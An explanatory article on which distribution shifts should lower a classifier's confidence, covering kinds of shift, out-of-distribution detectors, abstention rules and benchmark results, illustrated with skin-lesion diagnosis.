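# Which distribution shifts should lower a machine learning model's confidence

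## What a distribution shift is, and what lowering confidence means

A machine learning classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into categories. Its developers usually test it on examples held back from the same collection, and the accuracy they report holds only while later inputs come from the same source, which often changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital that uses a classifier to diagnose disease from photographs might buy another camera, start to see a different group of patients, or encounter a disease that was missing from the training set.

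A shift may lower a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Calibration is how closely that probability matches the rate at which the model is correct. For example, about 80% of the lesions that a well-calibrated model labels "benign" with 80% confidence are benign. The data a model receives in use always differs somewhat from its training data, so a model that lost confidence at every difference would pass every case to a person and be useless. Only some differences should lower a model's confidence, and researchers disagree about which ones.

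### Kinds of shift

Write X for an input, such as a photograph, and Y for its correct label. The training distribution is the joint probability P(X,Y) that produced the training examples, and the test distribution is the one that produces the inputs in use. Either can be split into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for a given input. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as both staying the same. Changing them produces three kinds of shift.

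- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. Different inputs arrive, but any given input still has the same correct answer.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. The same photograph now has a different correct label, perhaps because pathologists have redrawn the line between an atypical mole and an early melanoma.
- Semantic shift: inputs appear that belong to none of the categories the model was trained on. In symbols, P(Y|X) now gives weight to a label that had probability zero throughout training.

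Tamang and colleagues treat concept shift and semantic shift as one thing because a new category also changes P(Y|X). The distinction is still useful in practice, because the correct label is among the model's possible outputs after pathologists redraw a boundary between existing categories, but not when a new disease appears.

The joint probability also factors as P(Y) · P(X|Y), which gives one more kind of shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, some diseases become more common and others rarer, but each disease looks the same as before.

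The same term can mean different things in different papers. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists "label shift" as another name for prior probability shift, where the categories stay the same and only their proportions change. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, use "label shift" for inputs whose true label is not among the known categories.

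"Covariate shift" causes even more confusion, because it is used in two senses. In statistics, where Shimodaira introduced the idea in 2000, it has the strict sense given above. Much of the literature on image recognition uses it for almost any change of appearance. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), for instance, lists changes of style, changes of domain and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). A shift can fit either sense without fitting the other. If a clinic starts to see more elderly patients, P(X) changes even though every photograph looks ordinary. A blurry camera, on the other hand, can change P(Y|X) as well as P(X). A smooth brown patch in a sharp picture may be good evidence of a harmless mole, while the same patch in a blurry picture may be a melanoma whose distinguishing structure has been blurred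 away. "Nuisance shift" is a better name for a change in lighting, camera or background that doesn't affect the right answer.

### Four changes at a skin clinic

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a skin lesion and returns a diagnosis with a probability. It learned from photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that doctors hold against the skin. Four things now change, one at a time.

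When the clinic replaces the dermatoscope with an ordinary camera, the patient's disease stays the same, but a classifier can become less accurate. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* (Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial classifier on 350 lesions, each photographed with both devices. With the ordinary camera, sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions caught) fell from 88.2% to 60.5%, while specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly passed) rose from 69.0% to 79.4%. The classifier's malignancy scores were mostly lower, so it missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy fell from 79.7% to 68.9%, so a calibrated model would have been about 11 points less confident on average. The effect varied between lesions. The classifier was right about 203 lesions in both pictures, 76 only with the dermatoscope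 and 38 only with the ordinary camera. Distrusting every picture from the new device would have meant doubting 241 correct answers to guard against 109 wrong ones.

The next example is the violet ink that surgeons use to mark the skin around a lesion. The ink is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and dermatologists ignore it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a classifier with European approval as a medical device on 130 lesions, with and without such marks. The marks reduced specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, which means 41 more false alarms among the 107 benign moles. Cropping the ink out of the pictures brought specificity to 97.2%. The study suggests that many melanomas in the training images had carried ink, so the network learned to associate ink with melanoma. If so, the ink was not new to the model, and it raised the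 predicted probability of melanoma even though the lesion had not changed. The ink was therefore an excellent reason to lower confidence in this particular classifier, although it is no reason to doubt the diagnosis of the lesion.

Nearly everyone agrees that a model's confidence should fall when a patient has a disease that was not in the training set, since none of the answers the model can give is correct. Confidence often does not fall enough. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia et al., 2022) describes a public competition in which 64 teams trained classifiers on eight skin diseases. The organisers added images of other diagnoses to the test set, and *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 of them among the 8,238 test images. The algorithms correctly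 handled 6% of the images from untrained categories, compared with 26% for expert dermatologists, and the 25 best entries labelled 47.1% of these images malignant. In a clinic, many of those errors would lead to needless biopsies.

Finally, the clinic starts to see a different mix of patients. Suppose melanomas made up 20% of the training lesions, and the model gives a lesion a 50% chance of being a melanoma and a 50% chance of being benign. The classifier now moves to a screening service where only 2% of lesions are melanomas. If melanomas and benign lesions each look the same as before, the correction that *Shift Happens* describes follows from Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each probability by the new share of that category divided by the old share, then rescales the results to add up to one.

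melanoma: 0.5 × 0.02/0.20 = 0.05

benign: 0.5 × 0.98/0.80 = 0.6125

After rescaling, the chance of melanoma is 7.5% and the chance of a benign lesion is 92.5%. The right probability changed a lot even though nothing in the photograph was unusual. Confidence in the more likely answer should rise from 50% to 92.5%, so a shift can be a reason for more confidence as well as less.

The correction depends on an assumption that we cannot confirm from the photographs. Perhaps the new service differs because its patients are younger, the model already receives the patient's age, and P(Y|X) has stayed the same. That would be covariate shift, and the correction would make a correct probability wrong. Under the conditions that *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* sets out, data alone are not enough to distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift, so somebody has to know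 why the mix changed.

### How a detector flags an input

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same source. Most methods for catching OOD inputs use a formula to compute a number for each input, called the detector score, and flag the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold the developer picks. The system then abstains on flagged inputs, which means it declines to answer or passes the case to a person or a fallback system.

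The best-known score needs no extra machinery. The last layer of a neural network produces one number per category, the logit z, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, as the score and flagging inputs for which it is low. Taken at face value, it is a poor measure of confidence because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top category gets 67%, and raising the first logit to 4 increases that to 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

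The same score still separated noise from digits rather well, since real digits tended to get even higher values. Detection depends only on the order of the scores, which the usual measure, AUROC, captures. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen in-distribution one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.90 for digits against noise, and 0.95 for a network trained on ten kinds of object and tested on photographs of scenes. It was only 0.61 for a program that had learned to label parts of speech in newspaper text and then received sentences from weblogs, which closely resemble newspaper prose. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to predict which in-distribution inputs the network would get wrong, which is a separate problem from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

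AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a clinic has to choose one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still accept most OOD inputs at this threshold. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a skin classifier on 26 common conditions and tested it on 65 rare ones absent from its training data. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.721 and an FPR95 of 81.3%. Their best system, a combination of five networks also trained on examples of other rare diseases, had an AUROC of 0.830 and an FPR95 of 61.4%.

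In the clinical data behind that study, rare conditions made up about 20% of cases. In a group of 1,000 patients with that proportion, if common conditions count as the positives, as in the definition of FPR95, either detector would flag 40 of the 800 patients with common conditions. The maximum softmax probability would flag about 37 of the 200 patients with rare conditions, and the combined system about 77. Even with an AUROC of 0.83, more than 120 patients with diseases unknown to the classifier would still get a diagnosis from its list.

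### When a referral is worth its price

If the model's probabilities are right, the threshold for declining to answer follows from the losses assigned to errors and referrals. Chow derived the optimal rule in 1970. Suppose an error has a loss of 10 and a referral to a dermatologist has a loss of 1, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), which equals the loss from referring at p = 0.9, so the system should refer whenever p is below 0.9. For example, answering has an expected loss of 0.5 at p = 0.95 and 2 at p = 0.8, compared with 1 for referring.

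Errors are rarely all equally harmful, so the general form of the rule, given by Liang and colleagues, compares the loss from a referral with the expected loss from the best available answer. The system refers the case if the referral has the smaller loss. Suppose a missed melanoma has a loss of 50, a needless biopsy 5 and a referral 1. If a lesion has a 5% chance of being melanoma, answering "benign" has an expected loss of 2.5, so the lesion goes to the dermatologist even though the model is 95% sure that it is benign. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.5 and the system can answer.

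So lowering confidence matters only if it changes the decision. Under the simple 10-to-1 costs, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 doesn't change the decision, but after a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 the system refers the patient to a doctor. Correcting the confidence for the lesion from the screening service has the opposite effect. At 50% the system had to refer the patient, and at the corrected 92.5% it can answer "benign".

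Chow's rule needs true probabilities, so a model that ranks its cases well can still apply the rule badly if it is poorly calibrated. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but a threshold of 0.9 would then send every patient to the dermatologist. Scores that are too high cause the opposite error, as the random noise that got 91% on average would clear the threshold and receive an answer. Liang and colleagues point out that softmax outputs often approximate the true probabilities badly. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either, and they cite a finding that recent calibration methods can even make a model worse at choosing which cases to decline.

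### One image or a whole batch

Flagging one photograph requires different evidence from raising an alarm about a month of photographs. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish point anomalies, which are odd on their own, from group anomalies, which are odd only together. The changed mix of patients is the clearest example of a group anomaly. No single picture from the screening service is strange, but several hundred in a row with hardly any melanomas would be very strange when 20% of the training photographs showed one. By contrast, a photograph of a single patient with an unknown disease should be flagged, even though it barely changes the month's statistics.

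A batch alarm can be more reliable than a single flag because it draws on many inputs. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs will flag about 50 of every 1,000 when nothing has changed, give or take about 7 if the cases are independent. A count of 100 is therefore strong evidence of a shift, even though any one of those flags might well be a false alarm. A single flag sends one patient to a doctor, whereas a batch alarm sends engineers to check the model. The alarm doesn't show whether the shift has done any harm, and there are separate methods for assessing that.

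Researchers have given four rival answers to the question of which shifts should lower a model's confidence:

- Any departure from the training data should lower it, whether or not the correct answer has changed.
- Only a change of meaning should lower it, as when an input belongs to none of the categories the model knows.
- Only a shift that makes this particular model wrong should lower it, whatever has changed in the input.
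- Confidence should fall where the training data leave the answer undecided, so that several rules fit the examples equally well and disagree about the new input.

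## The view that any departure from the training data counts

This view is the oldest and most cautious of the four. Test accuracy is an average over inputs from the training source. If one in a thousand photographs from that source shows a tattooed patient, a test set of 1,000 contains about one such photograph. If the source has no such photographs, the test gives no estimate of how often the model gets tattooed patients wrong. Two classifiers can agree on every test photograph, and so have identical test scores, but disagree on all other photographs.

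Developers can't fill the gap by testing every kind of input that might cause trouble, because nobody can list them all in advance. Few people would have guessed that replacing a dermatoscope with an ordinary camera would make a skin classifier miss far more cancers and also raise fewer false alarms. So confidence should fall whenever an input is unlike the training data, because the evidence that justified the confidence doesn't cover it. The model may well be right about the unfamiliar input, but nobody has shown that it is, and where a missed melanoma is considered fifty times as bad as a referral, that is often reason enough to refer the patient. The approach also requires no labels for the new inputs or examples of what might go wrong.

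### From oil pipelines to current benchmarks

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, made this case for industrial uses of neural networks. He argued that companies were slow to adopt them partly because it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and that inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of error. He proposed a way to measure how novel an input is and tried it on a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, restate the idea as a procedure. A second model, fitted to the training inputs, estimates how common each kind of input is, and the classifier makes no prediction where the estimate is low, because it probably had too few examples there to learn a reliable rule.

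Roberts and Tarassenko's *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), published the same year as Bishop's paper, fitted a mixture of bell curves to "normal" states in medical recordings and used departures from it to detect epileptic seizures. Novelty detection is a natural fit for this task because a seizure is itself the departure that doctors want to find.

Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, also described the older rule of declining to answer when the highest class probability is low. This rule rejects inputs where the known categories overlap, such as a mole that could be benign or malignant. But an input can be far from all the training data and still get a high probability, so Bishop listed the distribution of the input data as a separate factor one must understand to judge a network's reliability.

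Some researchers still hold the cautious view. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues write that detectors should catch both unseen categories and known categories in a new style or domain, because either can make a model's results unpredictable. They compared 21 methods on both kinds of shift, and only theirs ranked in the top three on every dataset and network they tried, which suggests that the other methods performed unevenly.

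### Four ways to measure a departure

A density model assigns each input x a density p(x), which measures how thickly the training data lie around x. Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it must be integrated over a region to give a probability. For the standard normal distribution, N(0,1), the density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.05 at x = 2. A density detector flags inputs whose density falls below a threshold. If the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs exceed it, the detector for N(0,1) flags any x below −1.96 or above 1.96. For images, the density model is usually a deep generative model, a neural network trained to give its training images high density.

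**Mahalanobis distance.** This method starts from the list of numbers, or features, that a trained classifier computes just before its final layer. Write e(x) for the features of input x, μ(c) for the average features of the training examples in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score is

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ(c))

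The method computes a single score from a photograph's features, and the score is lower the further the photograph lies from its nearest class. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/2² = 1, while an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.5² = 16.

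To compute the **nearest-neighbour distance**, the system stores the features of the training examples and measures how far a new input is from the k-th closest one. A large distance means the input is isolated. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, this method doesn't assume that each class forms a single round or oval cloud. If melanomas came in a flat form and a raised form with nothing in between, their mean would lie in the empty gap. An input in the gap would look ordinary by the Mahalanobis score, but its nearest-neighbour distance would be large.

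Both distances miss any difference that the classifier's features don't capture. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

A **two-sample test** compares a sample of training data with a batch of recent inputs and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both came from the same source. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which first reduces each input to a few numbers, often the classifier's softmax probabilities, and then compares the two samples.

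The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time. For each value z, it computes the shares of the training sample and the new batch that are at or below z, and its statistic is the largest gap between these two shares. A classifier with eight diagnoses needs eight tests. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. This combination did best in *Failing Loudly*, a 2019 comparison of shift detectors by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton that used small images of digits and everyday objects.

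Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It needs a kernel k, a function that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ from the training sample and y and y′ from the new batch,

MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y)

If the two samples come from the same source, inputs are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero. To get a p-value, the test pools the samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as that of the original samples.

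Comparing every batch with a large training sample is slow. Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead calculate beforehand what share of in-distribution inputs should exceed certain confidence thresholds, and flag a batch when too few of its inputs do. They report that this cuts computation time by five orders of magnitude and matches or outperforms the best existing methods.

### House numbers that score as more familiar than the training data

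Density failed to reveal a very obvious departure from the training data, which was surprising because it looks like the most direct measure of departure. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. CIFAR-10 pictures held back from training averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap comes to about 3,300 bits per picture, which makes the density of a typical house number about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. A detector that flags low density would have accepted the house numbers and been more likely to flag the CIFAR-10 pictures.

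Two other families of generative model gave the same ordering, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow hardly changed it. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. However, a model trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than house numbers. Pictures of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits.

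Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The pixel values of the two datasets have roughly the same mean, but those in SVHN vary less. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. Under N(0,1), the average log density of data with mean 0 and variance v is −0.92 − v/2. Data from the training source have v = 1 and average −1.42, while data from a different source with v = 0.25 average −1.04, which is higher. For a restricted version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicted the same ordering whatever the network's parameters. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their density.

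### Density depends on how the input is written down

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect estimate of the true density would not solve this problem, so poor models may not be enough to explain these results.

Suppose the diameters of the training lesions are distributed evenly between 1 and 10 millimetres. The density is then 1/9 per millimetre throughout, so a detector that flags low-density inputs would treat all sizes in that range alike. If the clinic records each lesion's area instead, an extra millimetre of diameter adds more area to a large lesion than to a small one, so the large lesions are spread more thinly along the new scale. A 10-millimetre lesion now has a tenth of the density of a 1-millimetre lesion. If the clinic records the logarithm of the diameter, the 10-millimetre lesion has ten times the density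 of the 1-millimetre one. The lesions are the same in each case, but the detector would be more likely to flag large lesions when the clinic records area and small ones when it records the logarithm.

The general rule, for a reversible change of coordinates z = f(x), is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

For inputs with many dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches the volume around x, takes the place of f′(x). Probabilities don't have this problem, since the chance that a lesion measures between 1 and 2 millimetres is 1/9 on any scale. The choice of scale also doesn't affect whether a lesion comes from the training source, which is the question a detector is supposed to answer.

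Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can give the points any densities, including the same density everywhere, in which case a detector can't use density to rank them. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. So requiring a representation in which the data follow a standard bell curve doesn't help.

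Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody records photographs in coordinates chosen to defeat a detector. But ordinary pixel values depend on lenses, sensors and file formats that nobody designed with outliers in mind. Le Lan and Dinh constructed a picture consisting mostly of black pixels of many slightly different shades, with rare white pixels and still rarer pixels of one dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a perfect density model flags only the dark grey ones. The white pixels are packed into a tiny range of colours and the black ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the dark grey has a density of 0.0001.

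The argument assumes that the training density is above zero everywhere. If unfamiliar inputs fall where the density is exactly zero, it stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect them all. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) assume that unfamiliar inputs do fall there, and therefore attribute the house-number result to badly estimated models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest random noise in the pixels makes the density positive everywhere. Their position seems stronger for practical purposes, because real generative models assign some density to every possible image, and a detector has to rank inputs by those values.

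### A worse density model can be a better detector

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example that avoids images and disputes over coordinates. The training data come from N(0,1) and the outliers from N(2,1), a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The density model is N(μ,1), and the developer can choose μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the training data best.

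Density under this model falls with distance from μ, so the detector ranks inputs by that distance. With μ = 0, its AUROC is 0.855. The detector does badly on inputs below μ. It ranks x = −2.5 as more suspicious than x = 2, although an outlier is about 1,100 times less likely than a training point to fall near −2.5, and about 7 times more likely to fall near 2.

Moving μ to the left makes the model fit the training data worse. The AUROC is 0.919 at μ = −1 and approaches 0.921, the highest value any detector can reach here, as μ goes to minus infinity. By then the model describes the training data very poorly, but it ranks inputs only by how far to the right they lie, which is exactly what separates the two groups.

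This result can't guide the design of a detector, because a wrong model helps only when its error is in the right direction, and the training data contain no information about which direction that is. With μ = 1, an equally large error in the other direction, the AUROC is only 0.5. If the outliers came from N(−2,1) instead, μ = −1 would give an AUROC of 0.5.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis score is equivalent to a density model with one bell-shaped cloud per class. They fitted such a model to the features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all features alike. As they did so, the model described the training data less well, but its detection of new categories improved at every step. Among generative models of different sizes trained on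 faces, the ones that described faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. A modern diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, detected pictures of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on photographs of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures from noisy copies even though it had never trained on them.

### Two repairs and what they assume

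One fix is to score x by the ratio p(x | outlier) / p(x), which by Bayes' theorem is proportional to the odds that x is an outlier. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the example with two bell curves, the correct model of the training data gives a ratio of e^(2x−2), which rises with x and achieves the optimal AUROC of 0.921.

Someone has to choose the background distribution in the numerator, and that choice is a guess about what outliers look like. Le Lan and Dinh list several options, such as the training distribution with noise added, or the distribution implied by a file compressor. Plain density scoring is also a likelihood ratio, with a background that treats all points in the chosen coordinates as equally likely. So Bishop's method also relies on a guess about outliers, which is implicit in the choice of coordinates.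 This is a problem for the cautious view, whose main appeal was that nobody had to say in advance which differences matter.

The other repair keeps a single density but changes which values count as suspicious. With many dimensions, the densest point can be a very strange one. If 3,072 independent numbers each follow N(0,1), the density is highest when all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units from that point, because the typical distance is the square root of the number of dimensions. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is either too low or too high. If H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, an input passes when

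|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. The house numbers, with their absurdly high density, become suspicious again. The test worked on several of the hard cases from the earlier experiments, though not all of them.

Typicality still depends on the choice of coordinates because it uses p(x). If a change of scale makes the density uniform, every input is perfectly typical. Li and colleagues add that there is more than one way to be typical. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the all-zero point is at a very unusual distance from the centre, but the average of its numbers is 0, as expected. Someone has to decide whether to judge typicality by the distance or the average.

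Zhang and colleagues proved a more general limit, which Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extend in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Outside trivial cases, for any score that reduces an input to one number, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the training distribution. A detector that uses only this score does no better than chance at distinguishing the two. For instance, the density under N(0,1) depends only on the distance from zero. If a sensor fault turned every negative reading positive, half the possible values would disappear, but the spread of scores would stay the same. No single-input detector can therefore catch every departure from the training data, and each one covers some departures and misses others even if nobody chose which.

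### Alarms about harmless changes

Two-sample tests partly avoid this limit, since with a suitable kernel and enough data MMD can detect any difference between two distributions. But this means they also raise alarms for trivial differences. At the 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of about 0.19 between the cumulative distributions of two samples of 100 inputs each, but only 0.02 with 10,000 inputs each. A busy hospital would get an alarm, with a tiny p-value, for a light bulb slightly warmer in color, even if every diagnosis stayed the same.

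Scores for single inputs have a similar problem. Jaziri and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared several detectors' scores on different kinds of unfamiliar pictures. The detectors separated most kinds well from ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Flipped and adversarial pictures scored close to normal, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel. Flipping a picture of a truck still leaves a picture of a truck, whereas adversarial changes are designed to make the classifier wrong, so inputs with similar scores can have very different consequences.

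What counts as a departure also depends on how finely one describes the data. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that captures the breeds accurately will score every dog as far more anomalous than every cat. Detecting other species requires a coarser description, with only the categories "dog" and "cat".

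Li and colleagues also point out that developers often want a model to cope with pictures from another hospital rather than flag them. Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model remains. Suppose, as before, that an error counts as a loss of 10 and a referral as a loss of 1, and that a clinic changes its lamps. If the classifier is still right about 95% of 1,000 patients, answering for all of them gives a total loss of 500, compared with 1,000 for referring them all. If the new light has reduced its accuracy to 85%, answering gives a loss of 1,500, so referring is better. The photographs could differ from the training data by the same amount in both cases, and a detector that measures only that difference would flag them equally.

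## The view that only a change of meaning counts

On the second view, new lamps in a clinic are no reason to doubt a diagnosis, however unusual the photographs look, because the patients still have the same diseases. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a detector should flag changes in semantic factors, the features that decide the right answer, such as which object a picture shows. The model should cope with changes in everything else, including the camera and image compression.

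The task, or context, determines which factors are semantic. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a model that labels scenes, because the furniture is part of what makes a room a kitchen. But the room is irrelevant to a model that names objects, since a bed in a kitchen is still a bed. They argue that wanting this second model to be less confident about the bed means wanting a biased model.

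Using the room to identify an object is easier to criticise as bias when the picture is clear than when it is poor. Suppose kitchens contain tables 100 times as often as beds, and a blurry shape is four times as likely to come from a bed as from a table. The odds are still 25 to 1 that it is a table, so a model that took the room into account would usually be right. In a sharp picture, the shape might be a million times as likely to come from a bed. The odds would then be 10,000 to 1 that it is a bed, and the room would make almost no difference.

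Ahmed and Courville also point to situations where people want an alarm. An app that identifies wildlife should ask an expert about a possible new species instead of naming the nearest known one, and a diagnostic tool should recognise that a disease is not on its list. In both cases the alarm is for a new category, and users would find it a nuisance if it went off just because they had bought a new phone.

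### What the standard benchmarks reward

Researchers usually tested detectors by training a classifier on one dataset and treating pictures from another as OOD. But datasets also differ in how people collected, cropped and resized the pictures, and a detector can get a high score by detecting these differences. Sometimes the two datasets even share categories. TinyImageNet, a common choice of OOD data for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 categories, so a detector gets credit for flagging a TinyImageNet dog as OOD.

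To test how easy these benchmarks were, Ahmed and Courville built a deliberately crude detector. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10, so it learns which colours are common and nothing about shapes. Its average precision (the share of flagged pictures that really are anomalies, averaged over thresholds) was between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of the five standard tasks. On the fifth it was only 58.1%, because many of the pictures were patches of nearly uniform colour, which get a high density for the same reason as the house numbers did. A detector that measured the amount of edge in a picture got about 87.5% on that task.

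Their alternative is to hold out a class. They trained a classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, tested it on all ten, and counted pictures from the missing one as anomalies, repeating this for each category. All the pictures come from the same collection, so its quirks help a detector much less. The crude detector's average precision was 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing when a tenth of the pictures are anomalies. The maximum softmax probability reached 34.9%, which is better but still far from reliable. It detected deer fairly well (49.1%) but cars very badly (14.1%), perhaps because trucks were among the known categories.

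Holding out a class still leaves some unwanted clues. People usually photograph ringneck snakes in somebody's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector might respond to the hand or the track instead of the snake or the car. Ahmed and Courville therefore recommend holding out each class in turn instead of using one fixed split.

They also tried to make a classifier rely more on meaning by training it to work out how far a picture had been rotated as a second task. This was meant to push the network towards the shape of whole objects and away from textures such as fur. Average precision rose from 34.9% to 40.2%, and from 38.1% to 53.1% when the missing category was cats. Accuracy on the known categories also rose slightly, from 96.0% to 96.8%. Higher accuracy alone was not enough, though, as hiding a random patch near the centre of each training picture raised accuracy to 96.3% but did not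 improve detection.

### New objects and new styles

Testing a detector on a held-out class measures how well it finds new meanings, but not whether it ignores new styles. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) measured both with DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures of 345 classes of object. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes, then tested detectors on photographs of the other 172, sketches of the original 173, and sketches of the other 172.

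Their own detector was worst at detecting new objects in the familiar style, with an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.845 for known objects in the new style and 0.891 when both had changed. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, it flagged 37.5% of the sketches of known objects but only 14.0% of the photographs of unknown ones, the reverse of what Ahmed and Courville want. The maximum softmax probability, an older method, had AUROCs of 0.751 for new objects and 0.755 for sketches of known ones, so the newer detector was better at detecting a change of style but worse at detecting a change of meaning.

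The way it works helps to explain this. An ordinary classifier's probabilities are conditional on the input coming from the training source, written "in" here:

p(label | in, x) = p(label, in | x) / p(in | x)

Suppose a strange picture has a 10% chance of coming from the training source, and a 9% chance of coming from there and showing a dog. The classifier divides 0.09 by 0.10 and gives "dog" 90% confidence. Hsu and colleagues built a network with two branches that are meant to behave like the top and bottom of this fraction, and they use the top one as the detector score. But the training examples are all photographs of known objects, so they can't show whether sketches of those objects should count as coming from the training source. Hsu and colleagues intended a single score to detect changes in both meaning and style, so its response to sketches is a failure only if style shouldn't matter.

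Photographs of new objects can also differ from the training photographs in subtle ways unrelated to the object. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a benchmark meant to remove these differences. ImageNet classifiers usually learn 1,000 categories from a larger collection of about 21,000, all gathered in the same way. The benchmark takes 31,807 pictures from 637 of the remaining categories. They removed categories that contain or belong to one of the 1,000, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also spent 20 hours selecting categories that people can tell apart from the 1,000 by eye, which ruled out violas because they look like violins.

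Most of the apparent progress in detection disappeared on this benchmark. The maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.798 over 13 networks, and the best of eight other detectors had 0.807. On an earlier benchmark with pictures from another source, the best detector had beaten the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points.

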